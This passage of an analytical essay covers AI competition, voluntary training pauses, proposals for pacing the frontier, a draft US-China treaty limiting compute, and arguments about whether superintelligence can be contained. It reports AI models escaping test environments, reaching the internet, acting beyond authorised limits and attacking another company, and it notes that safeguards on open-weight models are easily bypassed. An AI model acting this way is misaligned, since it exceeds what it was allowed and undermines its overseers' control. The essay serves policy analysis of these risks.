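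Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience and promised more transparency about its decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving an Anthropic insider's personal view, makes the competitive reason plainer. The policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post reports hearing from Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy was binding.

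This is the clearest case of the year in which competition won. However, Anthropic gave up a promise, not an actual pause, and nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise when that became expensive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that it would have. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently.

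The new policy in effect treats the race as a stag hunt. This may describe Anthropic's incentives honestly, but it also gives rivals less reason to expect the company to hold back, and so less reason to hold back themselves.

### Pauses and dropped releases

Later in the year, companies held back several times without any binding promise to do so.

| Made public in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
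|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | An unreleased model escaped its test environment |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Alignment and security |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Training until 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
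| 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped | Poor results in safety tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment not yet good enough |

OpenAI moved resources to safety work during the August pause, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). On 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. It limited the model's most powerful features for attacking and defending computers to a small group of testers.

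The September pause was even shorter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access, set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. That was eleven days after the incident on 20 September. Google announced the first of its Gemini 4 models on the last day of the pause. OpenAI did not tell the public that training had resumed until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed it was still paused.

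At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the same month that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

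Anthropic announced the longest delay of any company, postponing pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and safeguards, was moving more than a hundred other employees, and had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans on a partisan website.

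### What the delays cost, and why companies accepted them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led an American rival by three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of that lead. OpenAI's eleven days in September would use up about 12 per cent of a lead that size.

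The real cost was probably lower. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the delay. It also kept selling new products, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that it released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month. Investors did not seem alarmed either. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, and Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that they rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is little evidence of why the shares rose, but they would have fallen if shareholders had expected the delay to be ruinous.

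Capital spending also suggests that no company planned to go slowly for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, the largest in history, according to UA.News. Much of this money pays for running existing models for customers, so it is only a rough measure of racing. But the same data centres can train the next model as soon as a pause ends.

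Each of OpenAI's pauses followed a security failure, so the company also had a reason to pause that had little to do with giving up an advantage. By October it had informed more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A car maker that recalls a model with faulty brakes does not show that it can resist competition, because selling the cars would cost it more than repairing them. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a similar case. In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and many businesses would not want such a model, so it is doubtful that OpenAI gave up an advantage by withholding it.

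Two other cases look more like real restraint. Astra's cyber features worked, and OpenAI could presumably have sold them to many more customers. Amodei says no safety incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November. If so, the company slowed down before anything forced it to.

Outsiders cannot easily check such statements, because a training delay caused by late chips or a failed experiment looks the same from outside as one chosen for safety. A company could describe the first kind as caution, though there is no evidence that Anthropic did this. OpenAI's repairs raise a similar difficulty. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

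The public record probably also overstates restraint, because companies have a reason to announce a pause and a reason to keep quiet when they notice a danger and carry on. A count of announced pauses therefore cannot show how often companies choose safety when it conflicts with competition.

Even so, these events do not fit the strict claim that competition forces companies to use every tool to the full. Companies left some of their most capable models idle, or postponed better ones, while rivals kept working. The events fit a weaker claim much better, that competition limits how long a company will hold back alone. Anthropic's current policy gives a rough measure of that limit. The company waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Part of the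 difference may be a bargaining position, and part may reflect the time needed to set up a longer wait. But a company that fears its rivals would be expected to hold back less alone than it would accept as a rule for everyone, as laboratories do in Gan's model.

### Attempts to slow down together

In July, employees of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". He had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

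The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company follows its stated practices. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of these agreements are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, while continuing to deny China advanced chips. He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

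Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of a new model, but would do nothing about a model that escapes from its developer or models that speed up research inside the company.

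On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It sets no limit on the speed of development and no capability level at which anyone must stop, so the companies can follow it and still race each other.

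The evaluators are the part of the plan that has advanced furthest. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Such evaluators could give rivals the early notice that pacing depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI describes lacking such information in its 30 November essay, "People must remain in control of the future". According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay says that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

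OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers keep their models below a shared capability ceiling until they can monitor them better. They would first have to agree on how to measure capability. One of his suggestions is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities might appear at 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones, and he does not propose that range as the ceiling.

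Exame explains why this would be hard to turn into a rule. Each laboratory tests on different data, so the scores are not comparable. Training after the first stage can also make a model much more capable without changing the score measured at that stage, so a laboratory could stay under the ceiling while its products kept improving. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. His essay announced no agreement with any other company. In October, after Altman presented three pacing proposals to employees, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had already warned that it would be difficult to get all the leading developers to agree on one.

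Amodei has since proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that the government could block models it considers unsafe, and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of such a law, but Trump could veto it.

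Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. Only the first is about competition. The other two would remain if every competitor disappeared, as would the ethos of progress, which von Neumann considered a greater obstacle to prohibition than rivalry. A company that says competition forces it to build AI may also want to build it for other reasons.

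Amodei also argues that competition can reward caution. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is at least consistent with this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists but objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence in order to lead by example, which induces others to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Neither of them has measured whether the example does more good than the extra speed does harm.

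### Who would gain from a slower race

Some critics think the leaders are calling for pacing to protect their own position. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued in Freedom Bunker that Amodei would let incumbents with many lawyers write the rules and shut out everyone else. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. The Chinese newspaper Global Times made a similar charge about countries, saying the proposal was meant to preserve American dominance. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports views of the proposal ranging from marketing before Anthropic's share offering to a plan that is far too weak.

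The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and would help to shape any standard. But each part of the proposals would affect competitors differently. Audits and risk assessments cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they favour large developers. A ceiling on capability hurts whoever is nearest to it and gives the others time to catch up. A waiting period slows the companies that rely most on their own models for research, including Anthropic.

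Two of Amodei's positions are also evidence that self-protection isn't his only motive. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he opposes any rule that would shield companies from lawsuits if they comply with it. An incumbent that only wanted protection would ask for the reverse. These positions don't prove good motives. A rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposes it, so its effects matter more than the reasons for proposing it.

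Others think pacing is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would address the complaint that leading developers are protecting their lead, since it would stop them too, but it is unclear what other countries would do.

### Trump, Xi and the limits of agreement

Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay. According to Alberto, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins." China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Each government thus gave the other some reason not to slow down.

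In September Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of what the White House now calls super intelligence, and on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also made clear that they would go on competing.

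The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on guardrails for AI safety but gives no terms. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

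A rule about military decisions restrains armies that obey it, because delegating decisions to machines could save them time in battle. Compliance is very hard to verify, since an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. The incident channel is easier to sustain, because it requires little of either side and both benefit from early warning. Neither measure slows the development of AI. On the day of the summit, a new American rule took effect to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in third countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington was thus trying to limit what China could build while discussing common safety measures with it.

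## Whether the spread of powerful AI can be limited

A government that wants to keep powerful AI out of most hands can try to control the chips, the weights of finished models, the research knowledge, or the people who have that knowledge. The American rule of November 2026 on data centres in third countries targeted chips. Most proposals also target chips, because they are the hardest of the four to copy or hide.

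### Chips, weights, knowledge and people

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the advanced processors they contain. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three firms make most of the fast memory the chips use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider this supply chain narrow enough to monitor, although China is developing its own. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

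Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common unit for counting AI chips, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 need 70 megawatts even before cooling. Satellites can see the power lines and substations that supply this much electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

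Model weights are easy to copy and hide. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), so they fit on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival government that no copy remains. Training one of these models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments could therefore enforce a ban on training by focusing on a limited number of large buildings, but to enforce a ban on running an existing model, they would have to reach everyone with a few chips.

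Nobody can take back a published research method, but a government can keep track of the people who might invent the next one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. But researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a small team with a new approach might need only ordinary computers. Tracking people would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

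### Ways to lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. He calls them pathways and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Owners learn to deceive the monitors |
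| Limits on training | Training becomes more efficient; new approaches need less training compute | Developers can train across many small clusters; bans on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states, or they go to war | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

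Training methods and model files are information that people can copy. Researchers can't unlearn a more efficient training method, and no government can recall a file from thousands of computers. Mistakes with chips are easier to correct because hidden chips usually become outdated within a few years, although better training methods can make up for their age.

The pathways also make one another worse. Chips that a government has lost track of matter far more once a dangerous model needs only a few hundred scattered chips, rather than 100,000 in one building. Barnett worries about distributed training, in which many small clusters share one training run over a network. Governments could respond by inspecting smaller clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but either step would intrude on more people.

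Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, to include any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or that someone could modify to do so. By this definition, a step he considers almost irreversible may already have happened, since Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to help build its own successors.

Barnett admits that nobody can currently identify a point of no return and concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for cheap precautions, such as a register of chips, but a weaker one for expensive precautions, because it applies to almost any technology whose dangers people can't yet measure.

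### How quickly a limit on compute wears out

A limit on training compute forbids training runs that use more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. It works as long as a dangerous model needs more than that number. But every year developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability, because they find better methods and better data. Suppose the number falls k-fold each year, and the limit is set M times below what a dangerous model needs today. The limit then stops working after

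t = log M / log k

years. For example, if a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and the law forbids training runs above 10^24, M is 100.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until a legal training run is enough | Until 16 chips can do it in about a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The compute needed would have to fall 10,000-fold to reach that level, which takes twice as long as a 100-fold fall.

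Legislators can keep lowering the limit, but it would soon cover computers that small organisations own. At a 3-fold annual rate, legislators would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to about 10^22 within four years to keep the same margin. If the law also lets anyone keep 16 chips without inspection, they would have to cut that number to one within two and a half years, or within eight months at a 60-fold annual rate.

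The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a fall of 2- to 6-fold a year. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues, is about 3-fold and covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023. The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training.

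The MIRI post estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once someone else has reached it. This rate matters more for a legal limit, since most violators would be trying to catch up. For each level of capability, the post identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold fall a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The weights are subjective, and the result may be too high if developers tuned newer models more closely to the tests.

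The post's own forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, the limit in the example would last about a year and a half. Across the interval, it could last from ten months to more than six years.

Other researchers also report wide ranges. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that capability for a fixed amount of training compute rises by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on its scale. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. Epoch AI adds that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban on research into algorithms would also have to cover work on data to stop the compute requirement from falling.

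*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the amount of compute. One was the transformer, the network design that replaced an older type in language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Someone with a small, hidden cluster would gain much less from such innovations than a large company does. A limit on compute might therefore remain effective for longer than the table suggests, and it could also slow the discovery of further improvements. But the paper's result rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

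A yearly average also doesn't show sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about 7-fold, which equals roughly two years of progress at the 3-fold rate. A jump like that could make a limit useless before regulators had time to lower it.

### What limits achieve today

The White House Accord sets no limit on training compute, so the main things slowing the spread of powerful AI are some companies' secrecy about their model weights and some governments' restrictions on chip exports.

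How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones shows roughly how long a company can expect to keep a capability to itself. The table draws on *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

| What was compared | When | Lag of open-weight models |
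|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | by August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concludes that the gap in cyber capabilities is narrowing, but the evidence for a trend is mixed. Epoch AI's October figure falls within both AISI's older and newer ranges, and the gap in general capability grew slightly. The real gap may also be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference could be because outside companies that host open-weight models run them badly.

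A lag of half a year is short. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in cyber capabilities, by about April 2027 one could match the GPT-6 Astra cyber features that OpenAI reserved for a few testers. Astra may have been an unusually large advance, in which case matching it will take longer.

Older AI capabilities can already do damage. Programmers who fix a security hole in the browser Firefox publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off a user who creates such attacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found that users can easily bypass the safeguards of open-weight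 models and that these models cost much less to run than closed ones.

Export controls work more slowly, by limiting how many chips a country can buy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and by 2025 it had extended its controls to chipmaking machines and to dozens of other countries. During the Cold War, Western governments similarly kept certain semiconductors and other industrial goods from communist states through joint controls.

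Buyers can get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them in another country, or using chips from China's own factories. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. They cite no source, so this is best treated as a guess. But even the low figure matches the most chips Barnett thinks training a leading model might need.

Smuggled chips are less useful for training than their total number suggests, because someone would have to bring them together in one place, where they would be easier to detect. Chips scattered among many owners can still run finished models and support smaller experiments. Legal sales also spread chips around the world. Barnett notes that most AI chips are still in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing fast.

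Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It is unclear how much of this lag the controls caused, because American companies also had a head start and more money. Even if the controls caused all of it, they delayed Chinese models by less than a year on average, which may be worthwhile but is far from preventing a rival from getting the technology.

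### A draft agreement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues have drafted a much stricter agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the treaty text defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. A council of the two countries would make the main decisions by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections.

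The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is strict, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model. Developers could keep running existing models but could add no more than 10^23 operations of further training.

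To make these limits enforceable, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

| Chips in a cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities expect to have registered it |
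|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

This schedule makes sense because authorities would register every cluster, except the very largest, before or around the time it could finish a forbidden training run, and the very largest are the easiest to find. However, the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and gather all clusters above the limit, which is inconsistent with the appendix's timeline, under which the smallest ones would take until the second year.

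Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow cables between them would allow people to run a model but not to train a large one. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, and repeat a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If they could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Chips that report on their own use could eventually replace many visits, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

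The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training outside monitored facilities. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses would be exempt.

A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of both council members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the draft, both countries would still be expected to rely heavily on their own spies and satellites.

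Members could impose sanctions on a country that persisted, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft asks members not to treat such attacks as provocations. This might work against a small state with few allies, but a nuclear power is unlikely to accept an attack on its territory, even if it had agreed to that clause.

The costs would be large but hard to add up. Governments would have to pay inspectors, compensate the owners of chips they took over, and build facilities to house chips from smaller clusters. Companies would lose most of what they hoped to earn from better models. Many of the data centres now being paid for could still run existing models, but investors expected much more from them. The United States would also give up its lead, and inspections could expose military and commercial secrets.

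Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. That assumption is now much less secure. Without it, inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues expected this to be harder and perhaps impossible.

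### Surveillance, concentrated power and lost benefits

Suleyman feared that containing AI might require watching everyone. The draft avoids most of this surveillance for now because few private individuals own 16 H100s. But if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, the draft can't keep leaving the public alone, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They would watch thousands or tens of thousands of researchers so that governments need not inspect millions of home computers. Those researchers would lose considerable freedom, perhaps for decades.

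Controls could also give too much power to whoever runs them. Two governments would decide which AI methods the whole world may use, and either could veto a change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written by two of the agreement's supporters, rates a coordinated halt as low-risk for war, misuse and loss of control, but medium-risk for leaving the world stuck with harmful values or a lasting authoritarian regime.

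Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom. A private company might build a superintelligence that it can control, which could leave 1 to 10 people in charge of the most powerful technology. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would see the agreement as creating powerful institutions now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come.

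The lost benefits are similarly hard to weigh. Under the agreement, people could continue to use existing models, and researchers could develop specialised ones for medicine or science. But von Neumann's objection to bans applies here, because useful and harmful techniques are often close together. A better way to train a model on medical records may also work on any other kind of data. Some proposals would also remove benefits that people have today. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can adapt open-weight models to their needs and work on them together. A ban on releasing weights would end this for new models.

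Barnett suggests that governments discourage the sale of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power over the internet instead. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, but small companies would depend on a few large cloud providers, some of which also sell AI models.

States that refuse to take part may be the greatest obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most states to join to get chips and security, and because the two leading powers would press them to. Nuclear non-proliferation worked partly through similar incentives and pressure, but a few states still acquired weapons, and Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence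 would be too many.

Barnett gives a more hopeful precedent for inspections between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear forces under the START treaties, although they deeply distrusted each other. But the treaties covered missiles and warheads that both sides already had and could count. An AI agreement would require states to give up something whose benefits and dangers are still uncertain. A state that expected such an agreement would also have a reason to hide chips before it took effect.

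### Delay without permanent control

Many of these objections apply less to a delay than to permanent control. Barnett and Scher distinguish an actual halt from an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI if governments decide to. Barnett's near-term recommendations would build parts of this switch without stopping anyone's research. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, limit chipmaking machines to a few countries, develop better monitoring, and make companies report dangerous capabilities. The United States and China would also exchange information about their large data centres. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the first steps in Scher and colleagues' plan.

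A delay can be useful even if the technology spreads in the end. If a company discovers that its new model can break into common software, six months may be enough to repair many of the holes before an open-weight model can exploit them. Protection against new biological weapons would take much longer. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. In Gan's model, a delay only postpones the danger unless people learn something useful about safety in the meantime.

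A short delay might also let governments avoid the most intrusive controls. Barnett thinks that governments would need to restrict research to hold back AI for more than a few months. In the example of a limit 100 times below the dangerous level, however, the limit alone lasts 2.6 years at a 6-fold rate and more than a year even at a 60-fold rate. Governments could gain more time by choosing a lower limit, but they would then forbid more models that are harmless, and they don't know how much compute a dangerous model needs.

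Factories would continue to make chips during a pause, so a country that left the agreement could quickly train a much larger model than before. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow the council to cap yearly chip production, and would require any country that leaves to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard it is to hold a determined state to such terms. A temporary agreement would have less of this problem if its members agreed in advance how to resume development, so that nobody gained by leaving early.

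## Whether a powerful AI system can be kept within set limits

If governments limited powerful AI to a handful of companies, they would still depend on each company to control its own system. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that nobody can guarantee such control, because of limits on what any computer can work out. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise.

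### What computability theory rules out

The argument starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to prove that conjecture since 1742.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no procedure can always be right.

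Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from stopping to harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will do harm could therefore also tell whether T stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

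The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that works for all programs. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a programmer can read a program that adds two numbers and see that it is harmless.

An example from the paper shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in a particular case. A "busy beaver" is a program of a given tiny size that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the record holder among programs with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but mathematicians could not confirm the record because they did not know whether about 40 other programs ever stop. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and mathematicians settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record. The problem is still open for programs with six states.

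The definition of containment is also demanding, since the control strategy must allow every harmless action. An inspector who refuses every program she can't prove safe doesn't contradict the theorem, because she also turns away many harmless ones. Engineers do something similar when they prove that restricted kinds of software, such as programs for scheduling trains, behave correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or climate change. This may be true, but it is an argument about usefulness rather than about what computers can decide.

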